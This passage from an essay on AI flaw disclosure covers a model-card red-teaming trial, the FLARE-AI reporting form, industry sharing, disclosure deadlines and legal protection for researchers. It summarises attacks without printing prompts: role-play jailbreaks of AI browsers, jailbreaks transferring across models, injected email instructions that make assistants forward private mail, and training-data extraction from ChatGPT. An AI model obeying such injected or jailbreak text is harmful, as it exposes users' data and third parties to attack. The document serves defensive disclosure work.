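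The change also makes the next report harder, because the card now excludes legal advice and someone who catches OLMo inventing a court decision may be told that this is out of scope. McGregor and colleagues call this approach *denylisting*, in which the developer allows every use until someone proves it unsafe, then disclaims it. Under *allowlisting*, the developer names the uses it has evidence for and treats all others as unsupported. They think a mixture is probably best. Customers learn more from allowlisting about what they can rely on, but both approaches let a developer shrink the list of reportable flaws without improving the model. The common-use rule is meant to prevent this, but the trial was too short to test it.

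### Weak points in the scheme

#### The card

The organisers gave OLMo a card with few details and deliberately unachievable claims, so participants had plenty to attack. Real cards often claim much less. McGregor, Anoke and Judd note that developers typically publish test scores without saying what a model is for, and a company worried about its reputation would have good reason to write a more cautious card than OLMo's. The trial showed that outsiders can find violations of ambitious claims, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do so when a developer promises almost nothing.

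A precise card can also mislead if the tests behind it are poor. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* reports that the organisers had assumed the published tests for OLMo were accurate, but found that faulty tests could give false assurance. Suppose the refund chatbot's 1 percent came from a test that left out damaged goods. A reporter who includes them and finds a rate of 4 percent has exposed a fault in the test as well as in the chatbot. Either way, customers would be getting more invented rules than the shop promised, but the developer needs to know which tests to correct.

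Sven Cattell, who led the trial for AI Village, came to doubt that companies could manage this on their own. In a longer version of his essay for the *Almanack*, *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, he concludes that checking reports against each model's card "doesn't scale". One report might require changes to the model, the card, a shared test or all three. He proposes a common list of uses and restrictions, each tied to standard tests. A developer would tick the ones it supported, and the system would generate a card from those choices. This would make cards clearer and easier to compare, although a developer could still avoid reports by ticking only a few.

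#### The judges

AI Village promised in its announcement that several independent experts would help settle disputes, but the guide for participants instead described an appeal to the event's organisers. McGregor and colleagues mention volunteers who took the participants' side in discussions with the panel, but don't describe any appeal. The developer's side made the first decision on every report and changed the criteria halfway through. Its members also wrote the main account of the trial, with two of the three people who had proposed the procedure.

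The Allen Institute's side also had little reason to judge reports unfairly. Accepting a report usually meant paying $50 from a prize pool, or $500 and adding a few lines to the card if the flaw was systematic. A company that might have to withdraw a product would have a much stronger reason to call a failure statistically insignificant. Farley and Shea-Blymyer found the judges' feedback helpful, but they won the two grand prizes, and people whose reports were rejected may have found it less helpful.

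The trial was more open with its data than most company programmes. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains all the raw data from the event, including every request sent to OLMo. Outsiders can use it to check a report's numbers, which they can't do when a company judges reports in private.

#### The expertise

Judges need to understand the reports they grade. The panel at DEF CON could consult legal experts on the spot, and it looked up whether chemical formulas were dangerous or illegal. But the judges struggled to grade reports in languages other than English. Shea-Blymyer's first report had used Japanese and Korean, and on the second day the organisers required reports in English. That rule kept the workload manageable, but it would have excluded many of the weaknesses that testers later found in Singapore.

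McGregor and colleagues think the panel managed to judge the reports partly because the participants had similar backgrounds. A public programme could receive reports about drug doses, local laws or insults in a dialect that none of the judges speak. McGregor and colleagues advise a developer that can't judge reports about a use to exclude that use from the card and train the model to refuse it. This makes sense for medical advice, but it would be much less fair for languages or cultures, because the people whose reports are hardest to judge would also lose access to the model.

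Experts won't resolve every disagreement. The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on why the user wants it, and a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and celebrated in another. The judges at DEF CON had to make such decisions themselves. A developer could reduce the number of these decisions by stating in the card whose laws and standards it follows, but people elsewhere might reasonably object to its choice.

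### Since the trial

AI Village planned a third event that would pay participants bounties for showing that the tests behind a model card were incomplete or wrong. It announced the event for DEF CON in August 2025, and later said it would be held online "in about a month". In June 2026 the group's programme page still listed the event as upcoming, with no results (AI Village). The 2024 trial therefore appears to be the only public test of coordinated flaw disclosure so far.

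No independent appeal panel for AI flaws seems to be operating in late 2026 either. The nearest equivalents are the dispute procedures at Bugcrowd and HackerOne, the bug bounty platforms that take reports for OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Cattell and colleagues cite these procedures as models for their panel. But the platforms work for the companies, which set the bounty rules. An appeal might help someone whose security report the company had misread, but it would be of little use to someone reporting court decisions that a model invented, which Anthropic's security bounty excludes.

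## How does one report reach everyone it concerns?

A flaw in one company's chatbot may also exist in others, but each company collects reports separately and rarely shares them with competitors. FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues designed, would let a reporter send one report to every organisation affected. At its public launch in July 2026, only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. The CERT Coordination Center and a group of large AI developers also pass findings along, but they concentrate on attacks and dangerous abilities. There is still no dependable way to report a flaw such as ChatGPT's invented court decisions to every company whose model shares it.

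### One flaw, several models

Carnegie Mellon University points out that many products run on the same model, so a weakness in that model may appear in dozens of them. If the model's developer repairs it, most of those products benefit at once. Separate models can also share a weakness, probably because companies train them on similar text with similar methods. Each developer then has to repair its own model, and can't start until somebody tells it about the problem.

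The security company LayerX disclosed an example in mid-2026. It got AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to ignore their safety rules by getting the model behind the browser to respond as if it were playing a game. A browser in this state might try to hack a website. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*).

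An attacker may not need access to a commercial product to prepare an attack on it. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that people found on small downloadable models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. But models don't share every weakness. When the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two models' safeguards held and the other two's broke. A reporter therefore has to try a prompt on other models to learn who else is affected.

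Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Some messages get no real answer. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, add that even researchers with personal contacts at AI companies can't be sure anyone will act on a finding.

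The confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties can also keep a report inside one company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether participants may tell a second company that has the same weakness. Anthropic has looser rules for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, which anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement and which Anthropic explicitly allows them to report to other affected companies. This programme pays nothing and covers only that kind of harm.

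### Twelve forms compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting forms from 11 organisations. Two of the forms belong to OpenAI, one to Anthropic and one to Google. Three come from CERT/CC, MITRE and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The other five belong to AVID, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, the 0DIN bounty programme and the OECD, whose form is a proposal that the public can't yet use.

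| | The 12 forms | AVID | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anonymous reports | 3 | No | Yes |
| Has a process for sharing reports with other bodies | 8 | No | Yes |
| Offers a route to publication | 9 | Yes | No, except through recipients |
| Required fields | 4 to 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Total fields | 7 to 53 | 13 to 19 | 17 to 30 |

The count of eight is generous because it includes any form whose owner had a process for sharing reports, even if the owner seldom used it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors.

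AVID is good at making a flaw public but not at getting it to the people who could fix it. Someone who reports a flaw to AVID has to give their identity and contact the developer separately. An employee who noticed a flaw in software their own company sells might reasonably decide not to report it. The researchers examined AVID's form in July 2025, before ARVA rebuilt the database, so some details may have changed.

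The shortest form, OpenAI's on the Bugcrowd platform, has seven fields, and the longest, MITRE's, has 53. Completing only the required fields on all 11 public forms would take at least 100 answers. Few flaws would justify that, but completing even three or four forms means repeating a lot of information, and each form may use different categories of flaws.

A long form can still omit information its recipients need. Developers and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because that affects which reports they handle first. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google include this question.

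Many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed, particularly the ones run by OpenAI and Anthropic. FLARE-AI's website therefore lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each. The list could help people even if few companies ever connect to the new form.

### A spoiled ending, reported once

Suppose a public library gives its readers a chatbot that promises never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. Ana, a librarian, asks it to write a horoscope for the murderer, and it gives the murderer's name. She tries the same instructions and the same question on chatbots from two other companies, with the same result. The behaviour breaks a stated policy, so it is a flaw, though a fairly harmless one. On FLARE-AI, her report would go through these steps:

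1. Ana answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last one stops the ordinary process, and the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Ana answers no to all three.
2. Her first two answers determine the type of report. The site has four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. With no harm so far and no likely attacker, hers is a hazard.
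3. She completes six required fields, which cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. She can leave out her contact details. If she can't tell which model the library's chatbot uses, she can select "unknown".
4. She can add more, up to about 30 fields in all, including steps for repeating the result and figures on how often it happens. She sees only the questions that fit her earlier answers, so none about an attacker's methods appear. The site also lists the published policies of the systems she named, to help her identify which ones the flaw may break.
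5. The site turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read.
6. The site suggests recipients based on what she wrote. She decides who gets the report, or downloads the file and sends it herself.

The file uses a format called JSON-LD, which attaches a standard label to each piece of information. One label marks the chatbot as an affected system, and others link it to its version and developer. If Ana had written an email instead, a program would have to infer which words named the chatbot. A company can use the labels to send the report to the right team automatically. Longpre and colleagues also designed the format so that software can convert a report into the layouts used by CERT/CC, AVID and the CVE list.

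By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy of the report, so reporters keep control of what they have written, and a hacker who broke into the site wouldn't find a collection of unfixed flaws. But if 40 librarians reported the horoscope trick, FLARE-AI couldn't detect that they had all found the same thing. Downdetector tracks website failures by counting user reports in one place, so Knight's comparison of FLARE-AI to it is misleading. Longpre and colleagues describe ways for recipients to retrieve reports and send back progress updates, which would presumably require some organisation to store the reports.

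Ana's report reaches three developers because she tested three chatbots. If she had tested only the library's chatbot, FLARE-AI probably wouldn't have suggested the other two companies. Some researchers who saw early versions were unsure whether to select each affected model separately or whether there should be a way to report that a flaw was widespread.

Ana's answer about bad intent also affects who receives her report. Under the design, CERT/CC receives security vulnerabilities, and the incident databases receive incidents that have caused harm. A hazard like hers fits neither category. The developers would receive it, and AVID might, but none of them is responsible for checking whether a fourth company's chatbot also gives away endings. If Ana had thought of a prankster spoiling novels for strangers and answered yes, her report would have been classed as a vulnerability, and CERT/CC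 might have looked into it.

The developers might also want more evidence than the form requires. Ana could fill in all six fields from one spoiled ending, but the judges at DEF CON in 2024 sent back most reports of that kind. A developer deciding whether to act will probably care most about how often the flaw occurs, but those figures are optional and a reporter in a hurry will probably skip them.

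### What is known about FLARE-AI so far

Between June and August 2025, the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and three from ARVA. Nathan Butters of ARVA is also one of the paper's authors. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted as much detail as possible. The designers compromised on a small required core with optional extras.

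Security researchers also used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. Some terms were unclear, and the form gave the researchers no way to say they didn't know which model was involved or to explain the files they uploaded. The designers fixed these problems. The sessions are decent evidence that the form became easier for specialists, but the designers also intend it for ordinary users and describe no similar sessions with them. Someone like Ana might have more trouble than a specialist deciding whether the flaw she found could help a person with bad intent.

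Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe. People who find flaws in other languages, as the testers in Singapore did, may need a reporting form in those languages.

Nobody has published measurements of whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, helps recipients sort them or speeds up repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. A basic test would have reporters submit the same flaw through FLARE-AI and the existing forms, then compare how long reporting took and how many of the affected companies received enough information to reproduce the flaw.

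At the launch on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described the site as a working demonstration. Reporters could complete the form, download the file and choose recipients, but the site delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. It listed the other recipients, and reporters had to send the file to them themselves. Reporters needed to write the description only once, but they still had to find the right address at each company.

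A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and said it depended on AI companies choosing to take part. No announcement of full delivery seems to have followed by early December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had some part in designing the form, but that doesn't oblige them to read the reports people submit. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems. AVID's newest entries date from March 2026, before the launch, so it has no public record yet of reports submitted through the finished site.

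Even if a report reaches every developer it concerns, it might not help them all equally. Longpre and colleagues warn that large organisations will find it easier than small organisations to process machine-readable reports. The start-up that made the library's chatbot, for example, might receive such a report and have nobody to deal with it.

### CERT/CC and the search for other affected products

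Unlike a form, a coordinator can investigate who else has the problem. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at CERT/CC's parent institute and advised the FLARE-AI project, told Carnegie Mellon University that a reporter who spots a weakness in one system isn't usually "looking across all the vendors" for it. Her team intends to do that for reports that arrive through FLARE-AI.

A report sent this way enters VINCE, the online platform that CERT/CC already uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. Specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI incident team review it and, if they think it's warranted, contact the affected developers, the suppliers and the companies that have built the model into their own products. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a vulnerability note, so that affected companies they don't know about might learn of it. CERT/CC also publishes its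 notes in a machine-readable format, so a company's security software can check them against the products the company uses.

This works best for a flaw in a shared piece of software. If a popular tool for building AI agents lets an attacker read private files, CERT/CC can contact the tool's makers, and everyone else can learn from a public notice which version to replace. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to handle. A notice might describe a kind of prompt that defeats several chatbots, but the companies that use those chatbots can't install a new version themselves and may not know which model their supplier is running.

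CERT/CC's form is only for vulnerabilities, so the team would have a reason to investigate hidden instructions that make several email assistants forward private mail, but probably not several chatbots that invent court decisions. McIlvenny says her team will be able to search across products once the connection is in place, and Carnegie Mellon's account gives no figures for AI cases received. CERT/CC's long experience with software makes the plan credible, but there is no public record yet of how well it works for reports from FLARE-AI.

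The US government has started a separate clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which people could easily confuse with this work. It is for sharing and patching flaws that AI discovers in ordinary software (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*), not for reporting a chatbot's behaviour. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had promised too much but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

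A bill from June 2026 comes closer to what FLARE-AI's designers want. It would create a voluntary federal programme for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their models, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of its sponsors. The House Science Committee (2026) text provides for a national database of AI flaws, either new or adapted from an existing one. NIST could run it or appoint another organisation to do so. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on the bill. A national database could bring together related reports that FLARE-AI doesn't store, but companies would still have to check it and act on the reports.

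### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious AI risks. When one of them learns about a jailbreak, it can now tell its competitors without anyone filing another report.

The agreement covers flaws that people can exploit, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data. It also covers attempts to access models without authorisation or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or designing new tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI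 Risks* (2026) explains that members kept the scope narrow so that the technical teams involved would receive usable information.

Companies have good reasons to share such information privately. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, and a company might hesitate to reveal weaknesses that a competitor could use in advertising. The Forum's legal arrangements also protect trade secrets and address the risk that cooperation between competitors breaks antitrust law.

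The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. It doesn't say how many flaws they shared, how many affected more than one company or how long the repairs took. The members may have prevented a good deal of harm, but outsiders can't tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the channel heavily and publish information about how much they use it.

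Outside reporters have no direct access to this exchange. If someone reports a jailbreak to OpenAI, OpenAI may pass it to the other members, but the agreement is voluntary and the exchange is confidential. The reporter would probably never learn whether OpenAI had shared it and might waste a day telling companies that already knew. A short message listing the companies that had received the report would solve this without revealing anything about the jailbreak.

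The exchange also leaves out companies that aren't in the Forum. In February the Forum planned a trial with non-members, beginning with other leading AI developers, and in May it was still working to expand. Another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced in August that it planned a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. If the two exchanges don't share findings with each other, companies could have the same problem reporters have now, which is that a message sent through one channel may not reach the others.

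Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports from outsiders all year, grade them by a common standard and tell every affected company at the same time. This would give outsiders the access that the Forum's exchange does not. The first company to receive a report, which may not want to reveal its weakness, would also no longer decide whether to share it. But the proposal covers only jailbreaks, so it might include Ana's horoscope but would exclude invented court decisions.

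### Will easier filing bury the useful reports?

Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful but that schemes like it have to handle large numbers of reports, many of them about minor problems. Software security already has this problem. In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). By October, some volunteers who maintain free software had stopped accepting such reports (Otto, 2026, *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*).

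Some of the extra reports are genuine, because AI systems have become very good at finding real bugs. OpenAI expects the number they find to keep rising. A maintainer may be as overwhelmed by 50 genuine reports in a week as by 50 false ones. Better filtering helps with false reports, but genuine ones require more people or software that can prepare repairs.

The evidence so far concerns bugs in code, and nobody has published comparable figures for reports about AI behaviour. The problem could be worse for those reports, because someone reporting a software bug has to find or invent one, while an AI agent could write up thousands of a model's ordinary errors overnight. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that reports differing only slightly in wording could flood the system.

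FLARE-AI could also increase the time wasted on each bad report. Suppose people submit 100 reports, only five of which describe real and new flaws, and each goes to 12 organisations that spend 20 minutes checking it. The organisations would spend 400 hours in total, 380 of them on the other 95 reports. The old forms were a nuisance for honest reporters, but they also made it tedious to send a bad report to a dozen organisations.

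A coordinator could check the reports first, which would take about 33 hours, and forward only the five good ones. The 12 organisations would then spend a combined 20 hours reviewing those, so the total would fall from 400 hours to about 53. But somebody would have to pay for the coordinator's 33 hours, and the companies would have to wait until it had finished. Reporters would also depend on one organisation's judgement, so they would need to remain free to send rejected reports to the companies themselves.

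**Asking for better reports.** According to Otto, an OpenAI executive advises researchers to focus on quality and clarity and to coordinate more with maintainers. OpenAI has also published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI discovers, based on work with the programming language PHP, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Both could help where reporters and maintainers already cooperate, as they did on PHP, but they will do little about people who send junk reports in the hope of a reward, because those people have no reason to follow the advice.

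Extra required fields used to discourage careless reports because they took effort to complete, but an AI system can now fill in 53 fields almost as easily as seven. AVID's newest tool already drafts a whole report from a web address. A longer form would therefore put off Ana more than someone with an automated program, so FLARE-AI's designers were probably right to keep the required part short.

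A company can restrict who may report by running a private scheme, which lets it give most of its attention to people whose earlier work was good. This is probably the quickest way to reduce the number of reports, but it favours people who are already known and might have shut out a newcomer like Dustin Farley, one of the winners at DEF CON. A company could keep a public channel for newcomers and move people to the faster private one after a few sound reports, as long as somebody still reads the public one.

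**Grouping similar reports.** The researchers who warned of near-duplicates suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning but different wording. This would suit the horoscope trick, which an AI system could rewrite in hundreds of ways. Recipients should group such reports without deleting them, because 40 independent reports of the same failure are evidence that it is common. FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports, so each recipient would have to group them itself unless a coordinator did it for all of them.

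A developer could have a program repeat a reporter's prompts before any employee reads the report. If Ana says the chatbot revealed the murderer in 18 of 20 novels and the second run reveals none, the developer can review her report last, but shouldn't reject it automatically, because the model may have changed since she tested it. This method would catch most invented results, but not genuine results that add nothing new, which were common at DEF CON. It works best with grouping, and a person still has to decide whether the behaviour matters.

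**Scoring severity.** Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in mid-2026 with several partner companies. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system similar to the CVSS scores for software. It grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of tasks it works for and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). If companies adopt the same scale, reporters won't have to argue about severity from scratch with each one. But someone has to confirm that a jailbreak works before scoring it, so a scale saves little time on false reports. It also doesn't cover bias or invented facts, so a company that used it to sort all its reports could leave those at the bottom indefinitely.

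## When should a flaw be made public, and is the reporter protected?

Someone who has reported a flaw to a developer still has to decide when to tell the public. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice in software security, gives the developer a fixed time to respond first. This suits a flaw that attackers could exploit and the developer can repair, but is less suited to biased or invented answers, which already harm people and are of little use to attackers. But companies and the US government have promised the most protection to security researchers and much less to people who test for bias or falsehoods.

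### Publish, wait or stay silent

| Choice | Who gains | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Users who can avoid the flaw, and other developers whose systems share it | Users whom attackers reach before the developer responds |
| Report privately, then publish after a deadline | The developer, which gets time to respond, and users if it responds in time | Users harmed during the wait, who don't know there is a problem |
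| Keep the flaw secret indefinitely | The developer, which avoids bad publicity, and the public if nobody else finds a dangerous method | Users who go on trusting the system, and other developers who never hear of the flaw |

The email assistant described earlier forwards private mail when a stranger's message contains an instruction to do so. If the reporter publishes the flaw immediately, thieves can learn the method, and customers can protect themselves only by no longer using the assistant. Setting a deadline for publication gives the company a chance to block the method first. If the reporter never publishes, the company can put off the repair, and the makers of similar assistants may never check their own for the flaw.

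Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while nobody else knows about it. The reporter can't tell when that changes, because a criminal who finds the same flaw won't announce it.

### The training data in ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include private information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT reproduce memorised text. The model almost never did this in ordinary use, but a certain kind of prompt made it abandon its chatbot style and output training data 150 times as often. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200, and estimated that further queries could yield over ten times as many. They confirmed the examples by finding the same passages in nine terabytes of public web text.

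Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, in late November. Several other people found the same trick in early August, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter, but they didn't realise that the strange output was training data. Nasr and colleagues hadn't realised this at first either. The method was therefore already public when OpenAI received the private report, although it wasn't yet publicly known that the output was training data.

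The wait still had some value for people whose details ChatGPT had memorised. They couldn't remove those details from a trained model, so an early announcement would have warned them of a danger they could do nothing about, and also told thieves that the trick could extract personal details.

The delay posed a greater risk to companies building products on language models. Nasr and colleagues concluded that nobody should use these models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. A company could have acted on that advice in September without seeing the prompt. The researchers could have published the general warning first and the method later, although a warning from well-known experts might have prompted others to search for the method.

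This case was also fairly easy to coordinate because the attack worked on ChatGPT but on none of the other commercial models the researchers tried, so only OpenAI had to respond. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and few community reporters have the backing of an employer that size.

### Deadlines for flaws that nobody can fully fix

OpenAI could block the prompt that Nasr and colleagues had found, but the model would still contain the memorised text, and another prompt might extract it. A reporter who waits for a complete repair of such a flaw may never publish. A deadline can give the developer time to block the known method, look for signs that anyone has used it, and warn customers about what remains. The reporter can then publish, and should state which parts of the problem are still unsolved.

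A developer may have a good reason to ask for more time, such as a plan to release a new model in two weeks. The reporter should ask for a date and an explanation. If the developer keeps requesting extensions without giving either, the deadline no longer limits how long the flaw stays secret.

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from three companies. The reporter tells all three on the same day, and one blocks it within a week. If that company announces the fix in any detail, it puts the other two companies' customers at risk. A shared publication date avoids this, but it gives the slowest company an incentive to keep asking for delays. The reporter could reasonably set one date for all three and extend it only once.

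People may have downloaded some of the affected models, and the developers can't replace those copies. Waiting until every copy is safe would mean never publishing, so the reporter has to consider how much to reveal.

Researchers often publish a finding but leave out part of the method. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes jailbreak researchers who withheld models' answers, printed only a few examples, or shortened the harmful parts. This makes a paper less useful to attackers, but also harder for other researchers to check.

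*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often don't know whether to release their findings, methods or prompts. Some share sensitive results only with a few personal contacts, so the public learns about the problem late and other researchers can't build on the work.

### Biased answers and dangerous abilities

The case for secrecy is strongest when a prompt gets a model to give instructions for making a biological weapon. Publishing that prompt could help someone cause great harm, and ordinary people could do little to protect themselves. The prompt should stay secret for as long as it works on any widely available model. The reporter can still reveal that the safeguard failed, when it failed and whether the developer has responded.

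Suppose instead that a hiring tool gives lower scores to applications from women. Publishing the flaw gives readers hardly any new ability to hurt someone, and it lets employers know to stop using the tool. If the reporter waits 90 days to publish, the tool may keep rejecting qualified applicants in the meantime. A week or two of notice would be enough for the developer to check the figures and prepare a reply. The developer may want longer to avoid embarrassment, but the extra time wouldn't help applicants.

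ChatGPT's invented court decisions are more like the hiring tool example. A lawyer who knew about the problem could look up each case before citing it, and an attacker would gain little. Flaws of the same kind can need different treatment, though. If a reporter finds that a moderation system ignores abuse in one language, publishing the flaw would warn the people who speak it, but abusers would also learn which language to use. A short deadline makes sense in that case, even though the flaw is a form of bias.

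### What can happen to the reporter

**Companies can close accounts.** An AI company's terms of service contractually bind users to its usage policy, which lists what they may not do with its models. In early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what red-teamers do, such as bypassing safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities.

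The safe harbour paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses and gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. In its terms, Midjourney warned anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen co-wrote the paper, which gives only the researchers' side of the dispute.

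Losing an account can end more than one project, because researchers use the same models for other work. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, some banned researchers open new accounts or disguise their connection to continue, which may add to their legal risk.

**Computer misuse law.** In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the owner has authorised. Companies can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. It is unclear whether the Act applies to someone who only types a clever prompt. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it defines the research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include bias or invented facts.

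Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company might argue that a model's safeguards are such measures. Wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

Concern about lawsuits seems to come mostly from experience in other fields. Longpre and colleagues point to legal action against security researchers and people who study social media. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's attempt to get a copyright suit by the *New York Times* dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT when it tested it. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, so this is weak evidence that a student who reports a jailbreak will be sued, but it does show that an AI company was willing to call unwelcome testing hacking.

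Fear of punishment can still affect which flaws people find. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, and text over images. Much of the testing used Meta's Llama models, because researchers can run them privately without risking their accounts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this research. It leaves out people who were too worried to start, so nobody knows how much research the risks have prevented.

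### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises to good-faith researchers. One was a *legal safe harbour*, under which a company would agree not to sue them or threaten to. It would treat their testing as authorised under the computer misuse law, give up claims under section 1201 and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

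Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, restore accounts it had closed unfairly and not block research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

A researcher could need both a promise not to sue and continued access to their accounts. If Midjourney had promised never to sue Southen but had kept closing the accounts, Southen would have faced less legal risk but could not have continued the tests. If the company had kept the accounts open without promising not to sue, Southen could have finished the research but might then have been sued for publishing it.

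In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had included, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and stop if they came across other people's private data. They would also have to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing it would break the law. These rules apply the software deadline to every kind of flaw. To disclose the bias in the hiring tool sooner, a researcher would have to negotiate a shorter period or risk losing the protection.

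An open letter published with the paper called on companies to provide these protections and more equal access. ARVA supported the letter, and Borhane Blili-Hamelin, an ARVA officer, helped write both the letter and the paper. In ARVA's announcement, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that voluntary safe harbours could also change how companies work, because a company that invites reports has to develop the ability to act on them. That is plausible, but a company could also promise not to sue and then ignore the reports.

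In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre told policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. They contrasted this with security research, for which Congress had encouraged bounties and legal protection.

### What researchers have won so far

#### The copyright decision

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions to section 1201. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers and their supporters requested one for work on the trustworthiness of AI, including tests for bias and other harmful output. Film, software and news industry groups objected that the exemption could lead to piracy, increase cyberattacks and discourage innovation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024).

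The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of its recommendations (U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024)). The Office concluded that researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, because an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't stop a company from closing an account. It quoted the safe harbour paper, which states that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions.

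Even so, the refusal helped researchers. The Office found no evidence that their usual methods involved the circumvention that section 1201 prohibits. It noted that most federal district courts to consider the question had held that logging in with valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the user lacks permission. It also thought that, if a company had a valid claim, the fair use defence would favour the researchers. These findings wouldn't cover breaking into a login system.

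The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reads the decision as covering three common techniques: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast someone can send requests. The article, co-written by Harley Geiger, who had argued for the exemption, acknowledges that without one, researchers have a good argument against a claim under section 1201 but no guarantee of winning. They also remain exposed to liability under computer misuse law, and opening a new account after a ban may still break the company's terms.

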